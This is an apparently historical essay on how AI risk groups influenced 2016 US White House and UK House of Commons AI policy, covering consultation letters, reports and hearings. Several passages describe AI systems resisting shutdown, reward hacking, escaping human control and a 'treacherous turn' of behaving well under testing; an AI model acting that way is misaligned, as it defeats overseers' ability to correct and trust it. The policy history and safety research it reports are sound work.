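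He also had qualifications that an intelligence agency would value without any link to Oxford, including a doctorate in applied economics and a master's degree in public health. According to the Computer History Museum's *Jason Matheny*, he had worked at the World Bank, a physics laboratory and a centre for biosecurity, and had risen from programme manager at IARPA to director in 2015. He kept up his contacts with the community after his promotion, speaking at EA Global in San Francisco, a conference for effective altruists (Matheny, 2016). The biography published with the talk described his work at FHI as focused on existential risk. "Community-trained" is still too simple a label for him, because his economics and his years inside the agency are enough to explain the appointment. His interest in existential risk may help to explain what he did as director.

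That summer Matheny gained a direct say in research policy. On 15 June Felten and Garris's subcommittee ordered a plan for federally funded AI research. The government had spent about $1.1 billion on unclassified AI research in 2015. *The National Artificial Intelligence Research and Development Strategic Plan* (National Science and Technology Council, 2016) lists Matheny as co-chair of the task force responsible for the plan, alongside Lynne Parker of the National Science Foundation, which funds much of American university research.

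The plan that came out in October included long-term AI safety among the subjects that needed more investment. The published list of task force members does not show who proposed the passage. Matheny was the obvious candidate, but he shared the chair with Parker, and ten other members came from bodies such as NASA, the National Institutes of Health and the Pentagon's research agency. The task force also drew on the public's responses, some of which had asked for this kind of research.

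### What the AI risk groups asked for

That autumn, MIRI published excerpts from 14 of the 161 responses, which it chose because they dealt with safety or the long-term future. This selection is the easiest place to find letters that raised AI risk, and it is useful for comparing arguments, but it does not show how common such concerns were among all the responses.

Bostrom wrote on behalf of FHI and a joint Oxford-Cambridge research centre. He called his four research topics "shovel ready", a phrase American politicians used for building projects that could start as soon as they were funded.

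- **Scalable oversight** means keeping a learning system on course when people can give it feedback only rarely, or not at all.
- **Interruptibility** means removing any incentive for a system to resist when people try to stop it.
- Preventing **reward hacking** means, for example, stopping a system from causing problems so that it can earn a reward for solving them.
- **Value learning** means getting a system to work out what people want without asking them directly, even though people do not always act rationally.

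In his letter, he asked the government to fund this work and suggested that Felten's subcommittee consult groups such as his own about where AI was heading. To show that the concern was respectable, he named Hawking, Musk and Bill Gates, then a longer list of AI specialists that included Stuart Russell, Ilya Sutskever of OpenAI, and Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg of DeepMind. For advice on funding the research, he referred officials to the Open Philanthropy Project, a grant-maker close to effective altruism that had helped to fund FLI's programme.

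Sean Legassick wrote to the White House on DeepMind's behalf about health care, data security and ethics courses for computer scientists, and supported a treaty against autonomous weapons. He did not mention the possibility that advanced AI might escape human control, although two of the company's founders may have been worried about it, as Bostrom said.

MIRI sent at least two letters, including one from Nate Soares and one from Andrew Critch. Soares wanted to bring together specialists in machine learning, in proving that programs are correct, and in the mathematics of decision-making agents. He believed their combined work might provide much stronger guarantees about advanced systems than many people thought possible. Critch wrote about how researchers are trained. Computer security experts routinely try to break into their own systems, and he thought machine learning researchers did too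 little of this. They had made rapid progress by building something and seeing what happened, but Critch argued that nobody should approach a superintelligent machine that way. He said researchers needed a theory they could use before switching it on, even for a test.

On FLI's behalf, Anthony Aguirre asked for more money to fund a long list of research topics, including how to keep systems correctable and how to make their reasoning intelligible. He argued that profitable AI attracts investment, which produces more profitable AI, but that research on safety and ethics can be left behind because it offers investors less. Ian Goodfellow of OpenAI made a shorter request for public funding so that, before serious problems occurred, researchers could start teaching machines to understand what their users value.

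Huw Price mainly wanted officials to take the question seriously, and again cited I. J. Good. To value an ultra-intelligent machine, Good had started from an estimate that the economist John Maynard Keynes had been worth 100 billion pounds to Britain. He suggested that the machine's effect might be a million times as large, whether good or bad.

Neither FHI nor MIRI wanted new rules. Bostrom said that regulating AI because of these concerns would be "extremely premature and undesirable", since existing systems were nowhere near powerful enough to threaten society on such a scale. Soares advised against broad regulation because experts were so uncertain about the future and AI could save lives in the meantime. He preferred incentives for developers to cooperate rather than race one another.

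This caution contrasted with the public campaign of the previous two years, when Musk had leaned towards regulatory oversight and Altman had proposed inspections. The specialists were cautious partly because nobody yet knew what a useful rule would require, and partly because they needed the help of AI researchers, many of whom already suspected them of wanting to hold the field back. In October, the National Science and Technology Council reported that commenters generally opposed broad regulation of AI. Bostrom and Soares shared that view, so officials who declined to regulate were not rejecting their advice.

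### The professional societies and the think tanks

The AAAI had more than 3,000 members and described itself as the largest AI society in the world. Its government relations committee prepared the letter that Stephen Smith sent, coordinating with the AAAI's president, Tom Dietterich, who had spoken at the Pittsburgh workshop. Smith attributed the talk of superintelligence to Bostrom's book and to "prominent individuals from non-AI disciplines". He thought successes such as AlphaGo had misled people into believing machines had general intelligence, and he did not want "false perceptions of threat" to hold back research.

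Sven Koenig wrote similarly for the AI group of the Association for Computing Machinery, the main American society of computer scientists. He complained that the media reported the opinions of "celebrity non-experts". Most experts, he said, thought superintelligence was decades away and might never arrive. He called both exaggerated optimism and exaggerated pessimism about AI harmful. If people expected too much of AI, he warned, their disappointment could cause a backlash against research and lead to fewer innovations.

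Both men used their societies' credentials to play down the risk. Officials who could not judge the technical arguments had good reason to trust people who built AI over a philosopher, a cosmologist and a car manufacturer. But Smith cited no survey for his claim about what most AI researchers believed. Bostrom cited one he had helped run, in which most of the experts who replied expected machines to match people at most professions before 2050. Smith's claim and the survey result could both be true, since a researcher could expect human-level machines by 2050 and still doubt they would become superintelligent. Bostrom's list also included Russell and Sutskever, so the dispute was partly among AI researchers.

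The AAAI's requests were bolder than its tone suggested. Smith called for a new, funded discipline of "AI safety engineering" and for research into monitoring AI systems and shutting them down if they behaved dangerously. He also asked the government to consider limiting the speed and scale of automated decisions in some settings, so that people could stay in control. His example of the danger was financial trading, where firms already competed to make decisions faster than any person could follow. Neither Bostrom nor Soares had proposed such limits. An official who agreed with the AAAI's whole letter could have dismissed superintelligence as a fantasy and still funded much of the research that FHI wanted.

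Business groups and think tanks were more dismissive. Tim Day of the US Chamber of Commerce, the country's main business lobby, wrote that fears of rogue AI depended on the idea that machines could become sentient. Soares had rejected that idea in his own letter, so Day's criticism applied more to Hollywood's portrayal of AI than to MIRI's concerns.

Ryan Hagemann of the Niskanen Center, a free-market think tank in Washington, made a better objection. He argued that officials should not speak of AI in alarming terms when nobody could quantify the risk, and said that doomsday scenarios belonged in novels and "high-school debate clubs". Bostrom's letter contained a survey about dates but no estimate of the chance of catastrophe. Hagemann still quoted FLI with approval on the value of safety research, and cited OpenAI as evidence that private companies and entrepreneurs were already dealing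 with the problem.

The Center for Data Innovation, part of the technology think tank ITIF, was equally impatient. ITIF's *Comments to the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy* (2016) urged policymakers not to give in to "unfounded alarmist narratives" about an existential threat. Industry was divided, however. Manuel Beltran of Boeing, the aircraft manufacturer, wrote that general AI had "dubious benefits and ominous consequences", which was blunter than anything in Bostrom's letter.

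### Stanford's report on life in 2030

On 1 September, while officials were preparing to release the responses, Stanford University's One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence published its first report, a longer statement of the mainstream view. Horvitz had launched the study in 2014. Peter Stone, a computer scientist at the University of Texas, chaired the panel of 17 academics and industry researchers, which included Oren Etzioni, who had criticised Musk. The panel tried to describe how AI would affect a typical North American city by 2030, in areas such as transport, health care, schools and policing.

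The panel found no reason to fear that AI was an imminent threat to humanity, and thought machines with long-term goals of their own were unlikely in the near future. They advised governments to recruit more people who understood AI, and to support research on its fairness, security, privacy and effects on society. Their conclusion about the threat depended heavily on their choice of 2030 as the date to study. Bostrom's letter concerned systems that might arrive in the coming decades, and he had told OSTP that current ones were not dangerous on that scale, so he could have agreed with most of what the panel wrote. But officials who were six weeks from publishing their own reports could now cite a panel of prominent AI researchers if they wanted to set aside the long-term risk.

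## The October 2016 White House reports and the Obama interview

On 12 October 2016 the White House published *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence*, its report on the summer's inquiry, and a strategic plan for federal AI research. WIRED released an interview with President Obama about AI the same day. The White House published another report in December, but it dealt with automation and jobs.

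People worried about AI risk could now cite a government document in which officials described the danger in their own words, although the officials had concluded that the danger should have little effect on government policy.

### A page on superintelligence

The National Science and Technology Council devoted about a page to the risk of losing control of AI. It explained how machines might design ever better machines, then described a "dystopian vision" in which people could neither understand nor control the result. If computers also ran many critical systems, the Council wrote, people would lose control of their destiny "at best" and become extinct "at worst".

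This vision is close to what Bostrom and MIRI feared, but officials did not explain why a very capable machine might act against people's interests. Bostrom and MIRI's reason was that a machine can pursue a goal that is slightly wrong. That idea appears 25 pages later, in a discussion of present-day safety, where officials quoted the example of the robot that covers up messes. Without it, the vision reads like a film plot, and officials noted that it had long been a subject of science fiction.

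They added that recent statements by "some influential industry leaders" had highlighted these fears. They named nobody, but surely had Musk in mind. They contrasted the fears with "a more positive view", which they attributed to "many researchers", in which intelligent systems work safely as people's assistants and teammates. A reader could easily conclude that the fears came from businessmen rather than scientists. The AAAI's letter had drawn much the same contrast that summer, despite the AI specialists on Bostrom's list. It was also odd to present the two views as alternatives, since Bostrom and MIRI wanted machines to be safe assistants too, and were asking for research on how to make them safe.

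Officials concluded that long-term concerns about superintelligent general AI "should have little impact on current policy". They thought it prudent to pay some attention to the possibility, but did not want such concerns to be the main influence on AI policy. They also recommended research on longer-term capabilities and how to manage them.

### The same policies either way

Officials defended this verdict by arguing that the right policies in the near to medium term were "almost exactly the same" whether or not the fears were justified. They wrote that the government should deal with the security, privacy and safety problems that AI already posed, which would build its capacity to deal with more extreme ones, and invest in long-term research.

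| | Same policy: deal with present risks and fund long-term research | Different policy: add precautions aimed only at superintelligence |
|---|---|---|
| Fears justified | The government builds skills and knowledge that it will need later | Almost no extra benefit yet |
| Fears not justified | The government has still dealt with real problems | Wasted effort, and perhaps slower progress |

The officials did not describe the alternative policy, so the right-hand column is a reconstruction of what they must have assumed. If the table is correct, the same policy is best whether Musk or his critics are right, so nobody in government has to decide between them. This was convenient for the officials because they had just read 161 responses from people who disagreed with one another.

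The argument depends on the claim that extra precautions would do almost no good even if the fears were justified. Suppose a precaution costs $10 million and would prevent $10 billion of harm if the fears are justified, but is useless otherwise. On average, it pays for itself if the chance that the fears are justified exceeds one in a thousand. The officials gave no figure for that chance and did not argue that it was too small to matter, so they must have believed that no worthwhile precaution of this kind was available yet.

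### Precautions that the officials left out

In the officials' defence, the specialists at FHI and MIRI had proposed little in their letters that the same-policies argument ruled out. Bostrom and Soares had both advised against regulation and had asked mainly for research, which the officials also wanted.

Other people made proposals that would be useful mainly if the fears were right. One was Altman's 2015 plan for inspections. Another came six weeks after the report was released, when Bill Hibbard of the University of Wisconsin proposed a large government effort to detect and analyse all powerful AI systems. Hibbard's *White House OSTP Report Underestimates the Impact of AI* (2016) pointed out that the government already did this for nuclear, biological and chemical weapons around the world.

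An international agreement is another example. MIRI's Malo Bourgon discussed the idea in May 2026 on the Clearer Thinking podcast, in the episode *Could an international agreement protect us from dangerous AI?* Treaties take years to negotiate, so early groundwork for one on superintelligence might be valuable if somebody could build superintelligence. If nobody could, the treaty would be largely pointless. The National Science and Technology Council recommended a strategy for international talks on AI, but the subjects the State Department expected to watch were privacy, the safety of autonomous vehicles and long-term employment.

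The officials' own recommendations included exceptions to their argument. They wanted the government to watch for signs that general AI was approaching, and the companion plan called for research on machines that rewrite their own software. Neither would be much use if AI stayed narrow. Both required few resources, and the word "almost" in "almost exactly the same" allowed for them. Having accepted these two precautions, the officials had reason to consider which others were worth the resources, but they did not discuss it.

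A government could also adopt the same policies in both cases and still spend its money very differently. The officials wanted more funding for AI research in general. They quoted Jason Furman, who chaired Obama's Council of Economic Advisers, as saying his biggest worry about AI was that there was not enough of it. This view is sensible if the fears are unjustified, but if they are justified, faster progress leaves less time to work out how to control the machines, and safety research should get the new money first.

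It is also uncertain how well work on present risks prepares people for later ones. Amodei had told the Pittsburgh workshop that it did. The officials reported advice from Andrew Moore, who thought AI systems were so opaque that the best protection was to list the bad things that might happen and test for each one. This is good advice for a program that labels photographs, but a machine capable of Bostrom's "treacherous turn" would behave well in such tests. Nobody in 2016 had a machine like that to study, however, so researchers could practice only on ordinary accidents.

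### "Very unlikely" within 20 years

The argument covered only the near to medium term, so it also depended on general AI being a long way off. John Holdren, Obama's science adviser, and Megan Smith, the US chief technology officer, who signed the report's covering letter, called it "very unlikely" that machines would match or exceed people's broad intelligence within 20 years.

The evidence in the report did not justify that much confidence. Officials cited a survey of AI researchers in which half of the respondents gave general AI at least an even chance of arriving by 2040. Those respondents could have thought it very unlikely by 2036 only if they expected nearly all of that chance to fall between 2036 and 2040. Officials cited no survey for their claim that private-sector experts agreed general AI was "at least decades" away.

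The report's better reason for doubt was the long record of failed predictions. It cited a review of 95 predictions made from 1950 to 2012, most of which had put general AI within the next 20 years. But the same footnote cited a study of technology forecasts, which found that those looking more than ten years ahead were rarely better than a coin toss. That finding applies equally to a forecast that general AI will not arrive for 20 years.

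Experts had also recently underestimated progress. The officials remarked that its speed since about 2010 had surprised AI researchers. In the companion plan, the National Science and Technology Council listed when machines had first outperformed people at various tasks: chess in 1997, a television quiz in 2011, Atari video games in 2013, recognising images and speech in 2015, and Go in 2016. The council wrote that the pace appeared to be increasing.

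Even if general AI was 24 years away, a government that waited might have had too little time to prepare. In 2016 the officials reported that major advances in computer science had taken 15 years or more to go from the laboratory to industrial maturity, and according to the plan, deep learning had taken more than 30. If research on controlling machines took as long, a government that expected general AI in 2040 would have had to start that research at once. This supports the officials' recommendation to fund research, but it is hard to reconcile with their claim that the concern should have little impact on current policy.

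### The people in the footnotes

Officials associated the fear of superintelligence with industry leaders in the main text, but in the footnotes they relied heavily on people from the AI risk groups, especially when discussing prediction.

The review of 95 predictions came from a 2014 journal article by Stuart Armstrong, Kaj Sotala and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh. Armstrong and Ó hÉigeartaigh had worked on the article at FHI, Sotala was associated with MIRI, and MIRI called it a MIRI paper when it noticed the citation. Bostrom had run the survey of AI researchers with Vincent Müller, another philosopher. The officials also listed FLI's 2015 conference in Puerto Rico among several attempts by experts to forecast the future of AI. For the idea of paying people to make accurate predictions, they cited a paper co-written by the economist Robin Hanson, who had been a leading writer on the blog from which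 LessWrong grew.

That last paper described a prediction market for science and technology. Officials cited it alongside a *Nature* article on an American intelligence programme that searched patents and papers for emerging technologies. IARPA, the agency Jason Matheny directed, had funded both projects. Matheny or his staff may therefore have supplied this passage, though the only evidence is the choice of examples.

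On safety, the officials quoted one paper at length, "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", by Amodei and five others. All five of its problems concern a cleaning robot. As well as reward hacking and scalable oversight, which Bostrom had also put on his list, the paper covers:

- side effects, such as knocking over a vase because the robot can clean faster that way;
- unsafe exploration, such as trying out a wet mop on an electrical outlet;
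- a change of surroundings, as when habits learned on a factory floor are dangerous in an office.

Paul Christiano, one of the paper's six authors, had written about AI risk on LessWrong, and Bostrom had cited Christiano's work in his letter to OSTP. The officials thus received the same ideas in a letter from an Oxford philosopher and in a paper led by Google researchers, and they chose to quote the paper.

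The companion plan quoted FLI's open letter of January 2015 on how to decide what good behaviour means for a machine. In a footnote on safety research, it cited Amodei's paper and an article by Russell, Tegmark and Daniel Dewey, who had worked at FHI. It also cited a more sceptical article by Tom Dietterich and Eric Horvitz, and a survey by Sotala and Roman Yampolskiy of possible responses to catastrophic risks from general AI. The plan printed Sotala's name as "K. S." and misspelled Yampolskiy's.

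Most of these references looked like ordinary academic citations. The one to Armstrong's article, for example, gave a journal title and didn't mention MIRI or FHI. Publication in journals probably made the work easier for officials to use, but the community's organisations had employed or supported several of the researchers behind it. Crediting the footnotes to academic credentials alone would repeat the mistake of judging Cotton-Barratt only by his Oxford title.

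### What the officials adopted

Of the 23 recommendations in the main report, those on monitoring came closest to AI risk. The National Science and Technology Council wanted Felten and Garris's subcommittee to follow progress in AI and report regularly to senior members of the administration, especially on milestones. It also recommended monitoring progress in other countries, and asked companies to tell the government how likely they were to reach milestones soon. This request was a voluntary and much weaker version of Altman's proposal that companies demonstrate their systems to regulators. The officials warned, however, that competition might make commercial laboratories more secretive.

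The officials had asked researchers what signs would suggest that general AI was approaching. Some researchers would look for a single system that could handle broader and less structured work, such as a robot that did all the routine cleaning as well as a person. Others would look for one method that replaced several then used for different jobs. A third group would look for solutions to particular technical problems, most often transfer learning, in which a system applies what it learned from one task to another. For example, a program that had learned to translate English into Spanish might then quickly learn to write poetry in Russian. The officials did not say what the government should do if any of these things happened.

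Another recommendation was to prioritize basic and long-term AI research, because companies were unlikely to pay for it. A further recommendation was for AI and safety professionals to build a mature field of "AI safety engineering", the AAAI's phrase. Smith had wanted the government to fund that field, but the officials addressed the recommendation to the professionals and their societies. The officials did not take up the AAAI's idea of limiting the speed and scale of automated decisions.

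The companion plan went further. The National Science and Technology Council made the safety and security of AI one of seven priorities for federal research. Its authors listed "goal misspecification" among the reasons why AI systems could be unsafe, meaning that the goal in the program may differ from the one the programmer intended. At the end of the same chapter is a paragraph on long-term safety. It begins with the possibility that AI systems will eventually make substantial changes to their own software, and calls for four kinds of research:

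- designs that monitor whether a system's behaviour still fits its designers' original goals;
- ways of confining a system while people evaluate it;
- value learning, so that a system can infer what its users want;
- values that a system provably cannot change by modifying itself.

The task force had turned MIRI's and FHI's concerns into a list of topics a federal agency could fund. Value learning was also on Bostrom's list, and the last topic resembled the guarantees Soares wanted. But interruptibility, which Bostrom had included so that people could halt a capable system, was not among these four topics or the five problems in Amodei's paper.

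This was adoption in a limited sense. The plan assigned no money to long-term safety, set no research agenda for any particular agency, and ended with general recommendations to coordinate research and to study the AI workforce. The Obama administration had about three months left. According to the Computing Research Association (2016), the plan also received less press than the main report. But it lasted. The AAAI (2018) told the Trump administration that the plan had been "a significant document" for setting priorities, and the administration issued an updated *National AI R&D Strategic Plan* (2019).

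### Obama's interview with WIRED

Obama was guest editor of WIRED's November issue. MIT News reported that he chose Joi Ito, the director of the MIT Media Lab, for a conversation about AI. According to *Obama*, an account of the interview on the technology news site Futurism, the two met at the White House in August, with the magazine's editor, Scott Dadich, as moderator. OSTP had received all its letters by then but had not published its conclusions. Obama's answers matched those conclusions closely, probably because the same staff had briefed him. Ito praised the president's "amazing team", which included Smith and Felten.

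Obama did not bring up superintelligence himself. MIRI described him as answering questions about AI risk and Bostrom's book, and in the transcript WIRED published, Dadich brought up Musk and Bostrom as people who were worried. Obama remarked that "all of us have spoken to folks like Elon Musk" who were concerned about a superintelligent machine. Because Dadich had already named Musk, the remark is weak evidence that Musk was on Obama's mind. It does make it more believable that Musk had raised the subject with him, since Obama, unlike Musk in court ten years later, had nothing to gain from saying so. But "all of us" could refer to many conversations, and Obama did not mention a private meeting or a request for regulation.

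Obama began with threats he considered more urgent. Futurism quoted him as telling his national security team, "don't worry as much yet about machines taking over the world". He wanted them to worry instead about hostile governments and other groups using AI to break into computer systems, which he saw as an extension of existing cybersecurity work. On regulation, he wanted a "relatively light touch" at first, with heavy investment in research and more government involvement as the technology matured. He also observed that most people were worried about their jobs, not the singularity.

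Crosbie reported in *Inverse* that Obama considered a takeover by machines still a "reasonably long way away". Obama thought it prudent to look for benchmarks that would show general AI developing. If people saw it coming over three decades or five, he said, their children or grandchildren could "figure it out". His suggestion matched the officials' recommendation on milestones and relied on the same long lead time.

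Ito replied that general AI would need a dozen or two breakthroughs, which people could watch for. Obama joked that somebody should stay close to the power cord and pull it out of the wall when the moment came. That would work only if people recognised the moment in time and could still reach the plug, and Bostrom doubted both. A few weeks earlier, he had asked Obama's science office to fund research on interruptibility.

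### Reactions to the reports

MIRI called the main report "very promising" and singled out its recommendation to invest in research on longer-term capabilities, which was close to what Soares had requested. Its post also reprinted the passage about "little impact on current policy" without complaint. Journalists were more likely to notice that passage. Engadget's *The White House reveals proposals to research and fund AI* quoted it and left out the research on long-term risks.

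Alan Bundy, an AI researcher at the University of Edinburgh, was equally pleased, but for the opposite reason. In *Review of “Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence”*, Bundy (2017) praised the officials for "wisely" ignoring concerns about the singularity. He saw no sign that the disappointing progress towards general AI would improve in the foreseeable future, and he repeated their argument that the immediate actions should be the same in either case. His criticisms were about nearer-term concerns, such as the possibility that AI would destroy jobs faster than society could adjust, even if new ones eventually replaced them.

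The same-policies argument was a good compromise in that MIRI could welcome the research and Bundy could welcome the dismissal without either having to persuade the other. It was less satisfying for anyone who wanted the government to act soon in case AI became very powerful.

Hibbard was one of those people. His 2002 book had called for democratic control over the development of superintelligent machines. He mocked the officials for writing that many people compared AI's promise to the impact of mobile computing. He thought the right comparison was the evolution of the human brain, and suspected that the officials knew better but did not want to alarm the public. Hibbard wanted the public to have a right to know the purpose and workings of every advanced AI system. He anticipated the objection that this would help criminals build dangerous systems, and answered it with the programme of detection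 and the example of Volkswagen, which had hidden its cheating on emissions tests in secret software.

His main fear was different from MIRI's. He expected wealthy people to buy machines far more intelligent than anyone else could afford, until ordinary people could no longer follow the most important policy discussions. He saw as much danger in the owners of AI as in the machines, so research on keeping a system working toward its owner's goals would not have reassured him.

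In *Artificial Intelligence and the 'Good Society'*, Cath, Wachter and colleagues (2017) compared the White House report with reports that the European Parliament and the House of Commons had also issued that October. They judged that all three dealt adequately with various ethical, social and economic questions, but that none offered an overall political vision or a long-term strategy for the kind of society AI should help to create. Although they worked at the same university as Bostrom, at the Oxford Internet Institute, their complaint about the long term was quite different from his, because they were not asking for a plan to control superintelligence.

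## The House of Commons inquiry into robotics and artificial intelligence, 2016

On 12 October 2016, the day the White House published its two reports, a House of Commons committee published its own. It recommended a permanent national commission on AI. Four AI risk groups had asked the committee for something similar that spring. The committee published its evidence and the government had to reply to its recommendations, so readers can trace the proposal from the groups' submission to what ministers eventually did.

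### How the inquiry began

The House of Commons Science and Technology Committee had been running "evidence checks", in which it asked the government for a short statement of the evidence behind a policy. It began the inquiry because the government could not produce one for AI. *Robotics and artificial intelligence* (2016), the committee's report, gives this reason without mentioning Hawking, Musk or the Oxford researchers, and adds that policymakers tend to examine new technologies too late to have much influence on them.

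The committee opened the inquiry on 22 March and asked for evidence on four subjects: jobs and skills, economic opportunities, research funding, and social, legal and ethical issues. AI risk fell only under the last of these. The 67 written submissions included Huw Price's paper, a joint paper from FHI, CSER, the Global Priorities Project and FLI, and a separate paper from the Global Priorities Project. A group of 61 primary school pupils also wrote in, and most wanted robots to help disabled people move and walk.

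Twelve witnesses gave evidence in person, over two sessions. Owen Cotton-Barratt was the only one who appeared under the name of an AI risk organisation. Michael Osborne gave evidence at the second session, on 28 June. Sandberg counted him among the FHI staff invited to Parliament, but the Science and Technology Committee listed him as an associate professor of machine learning at Oxford. The other witnesses that day came from University College London, a government innovation agency and companies such as Deloitte and Microsoft. Osborne told the MPs that researchers had concentrated on making programs perform slightly better and had treated understanding them as a secondary goal.

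Between the two sessions, Nicola Blackwood, the committee's chair, and two other members visited Google DeepMind in London and questioned two of its founders, Mustafa Suleyman and Demis Hassabis. The published notes cover games, hospital work, ethics and safety, including "safe exploration", one of the problems in Amodei's paper. They do not mention superintelligence, although Hassabis had taught Musk to worry about AI four years earlier. DeepMind's letter to the White House that summer did not mention it either.

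### The first panel on 24 May

Blackwood opened the first session with Musk's remark about summoning a demon, and asked Nick Jennings how far AI had really got. Jennings, a computer scientist and until recently a chief scientific adviser in government, spoke for a Royal Society working group on machine learning. He said that narrow AI was already in everyday use, but that general AI was "an extremely long way away".

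Graham Stringer, a Labour MP, asked half-apologetically whether machines might get out of control as they do in *The Terminator*. Rob Buckingham, who directed a robotics centre at the UK Atomic Energy Authority, warned that science fiction would distract people from the effects on jobs and growth. Jennings said that nobody in the room would be troubled by this in their lifetime. Stephen Muggleton, representing the AAAI, agreed that it was very far off.

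Stringer pointed out that they had not ruled it out. Philip Nelson, chair of Research Councils UK, which brought together the main public funders of research, replied that good regulation would prevent such scenarios. He used aviation as his model, saying that people are comfortable flying because an authority regulates it and investigators examine every accident. Neither Nelson nor any of the MPs raised Bostrom's objection that people could not safely rely on learning from accidents with a superintelligence.

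The four men knew far more about building AI than Cotton-Barratt did, but they gave the MPs little evidence about timing. Jennings argued that nobody yet knew how to build general AI, which was true but did not show how long it would take to find out. The panel also wanted public confidence and government funding. Nelson thought a national programme of robotics centres would cost hundreds of millions of pounds. People asking for that sum have a reason to steer the conversation away from killer robots, though the panel may still have been right.

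### Cotton-Barratt's evidence

Cotton-Barratt gave evidence next, alongside Richard Moyes of Article 36, a group that campaigns for limits on autonomous weapons. Blackwood asked both men how close general-purpose machines were. Cotton-Barratt said it was extremely hard to be confident, and cited surveys of AI researchers. The average expert gave human-level AI an even chance of arriving by some date between 2040 and 2050, and perhaps a 10 per cent chance of arriving in the 2020s. He acknowledged that people who had chosen to work on AI might be optimists, but thought they knew the technology better than outsiders.

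These forecasts came from surveys and were not his own. Blackwood then turned to Moyes and repeated the second figure, a hedged estimate, as "the potential for artificial general intelligence in the 2020s", without mentioning the surveys.

The survey averages were hard to reconcile with what the first panel had said. On those averages, an MP aged 45 in 2016 would be between 69 and 79 when human-level AI became as likely as not, so might well live to see it. Jennings was talking specifically about machines that turn on people, and someone could expect human-level AI by 2050 and still think it would be harmless. But he had also called general AI a distant prospect, and he was a leading member of the profession that the surveys were supposed to represent. The surveys were also weak evidence, and Cotton-Barratt and his colleagues had warned the Finnish diplomats as much about one of them.

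Blackwood then quoted the article in which Hawking and his colleagues said that AI could be the best or the worst thing ever to happen to humanity. She put the question to Moyes, who said that general AI was not his area. Cotton-Barratt answered instead. He said that the result might also be somewhere between the two, but that a technology that could transform society deserved attention even if it was decades away.

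The chair drew two of her questions from Musk and Hawking and put them to a mathematician with an Oxford title. Members of the House of Commons Science and Technology Committee drew even more on Hollywood, bringing up *Star Trek*, *Demolition Man* and *Captain America*, according to the committee's published transcript. Famous people and films had put loss of control on the agenda but offered MPs no guidance on what to do about it.

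Cotton-Barratt's main advice to the MPs was to make sure that rules written for the next few years would still work after "quite radical improvements" in what machines could do, because arrangements tend to last once they are set up. He advised them not to attempt a definitive answer to the long-term questions.

A law might, for example, let a machine choose a treatment as long as a doctor approves it. The approval is a safeguard while the doctor can follow the machine's reasoning, but if the machine becomes much better at medicine than any doctor, the approval becomes a formality even though the law hasn't changed. Cotton-Barratt suggested that machines could make small decisions alone but should consult a person in a meaningful way about important ones. This principle might last longer because it depends on how much is at stake, so a more capable machine would not automatically get more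 freedom. It would not ensure that the person could understand the question, so he also wanted research on making machines' decisions transparent.

Blackwood asked whether it was too early for such research or whether too few people were doing it. The witness said it was mostly the second. He conceded that it would be too early for most technologies, because researchers learn more easily from a machine that exists than from one they have to imagine. He made an exception for AI only because its effects might be so extreme.

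Chris Green, a Conservative, asked how anyone would achieve "value alignment" between machines and people's moral codes. Specialists used the term for making a machine's goals match people's, and Green or the committee's staff had probably picked it up from the written evidence. Cotton-Barratt replied that researchers were still working out which questions to ask. At the end of the session he said that alignment might turn out to be easy or hard, that reasonable people held each view, and that the government should not assume it would be easy. He wanted the government to support academic research or carry out its own studies.

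### The Warnock precedent

In their joint submission, FHI, CSER, the Global Priorities Project and FLI made a more ambitious request, suggesting that the country could best use its expertise through a "Warnock-style" commission on AI.

In 1982, four years after the first baby conceived through in vitro fertilisation (IVF) was born, the government asked the philosopher Mary Warnock to chair an inquiry into fertility treatment and research on human embryos. Her committee could not settle the deep disagreement about the moral status of an embryo, but it could propose rules that most people would tolerate. In 1984 it recommended that scientists not keep an embryo alive in the laboratory for more than 14 days, and that a public authority license clinics and researchers. Parliament made both proposals law in 1990.

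This precedent appealed to the AI risk groups because a philosopher had led the work, Parliament had acted on it, and British embryo research had continued under rules that the public broadly trusted. Jennings, who thought general AI was a long way off, also praised it to the MPs. He contrasted it with genetically modified crops, where he thought scientists and officials had not consulted the public early enough.

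The comparison was imperfect because Warnock's committee could question doctors who were already treating patients and see what an embryo looked like at 14 days, whereas a commission on general AI would have had to write rules for a machine nobody had built. Her committee also stopped work once it had reported, but AI was changing so fast that a single report would soon be out of date.

To address the second problem, the MPs recommended a standing Commission on Artificial Intelligence at the Alan Turing Institute, the national institute for data science. It would examine the social, ethical and legal implications of "recent and potential developments", establish principles for developing and using AI, and advise the government on any regulation needed to limit its progress. Its members would include lawyers, philosophers, social scientists, engineers and computer scientists, along with people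 from industry, charities and the general public.

The mention of limits on AI's progress was the part of the commission's remit closest to AI risk. The commission could have asked whether some machines were too dangerous to build, but the MPs did not tell it to. They also thought it was too soon to regulate the whole field.

### How much credit the AI risk groups deserve

The MPs cited the AI risk groups' joint submission in the paragraphs leading up to this recommendation. It is unclear whether the submission led to the recommendation, because others had made similar proposals.

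| Proposal | What its supporters wanted | What it shared with the MPs' Commission |
|---|---|---|
| Council of Data Ethics, from the same committee, early 2016 | A body to balance privacy and security against public benefit | A home at the Alan Turing Institute |
| Machine Intelligence Commission, from Nesta, February 2016 | Powers like those of the former Royal Commission on Environmental Pollution | The word "Commission", and AI as its subject |
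| "Warnock-style" commission, from FHI, CSER, the Global Priorities Project and FLI, and also from Future Advocacy | An examination of AI like Warnock's of IVF | A focus on ethics |
| Standing body under the chief scientific adviser, from Price | Monitoring of AI's long-term future | Permanence |

Nesta, a foundation that promotes innovation, had published its proposal before the inquiry opened. The MPs quoted its chief executive, Geoff Mulgan, who argued that it was "currently no-one's job to work out what needs to be done". Future Advocacy, a London think tank, made the Warnock comparison in its own submission. In a footnote, the committee named the four AI risk groups and said that Future Advocacy had made the same point.

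Earlier in 2016 the MPs had recommended a Council of Data Ethics, and the government had agreed and was setting it up at the Turing Institute. That precedent also made it easy for the committee to ask for a related body. The committee would probably have proposed something like the Commission even if FHI had never written to it, although perhaps with less emphasis on ethics.

Matt Warman, a Conservative MP, asked Cotton-Barratt whether the country needed a council for AI ethics as well as the one for data science. Cotton-Barratt did not press for one. He said that data science might be the right level for now, since it involved many of the same algorithms, and that the government could reconsider the question in a few years.

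He also sent the committee a written note in his own name, apparently after the hearing. The MPs quoted his suggestion of a broad "community of interest" of AI researchers, social scientists, ethicists, industry and ministries. In its announcement about the inquiry, the Oxford Martin School said FHI had proposed a standing body with that membership. This is closer to what the MPs recommended than a temporary inquiry like Warnock's. The school also said FHI wanted regulatory bodies in industry and government, which is hard to reconcile with Bostrom's advice to the White House that July, unless FHI had only nearer-term risks in mind.

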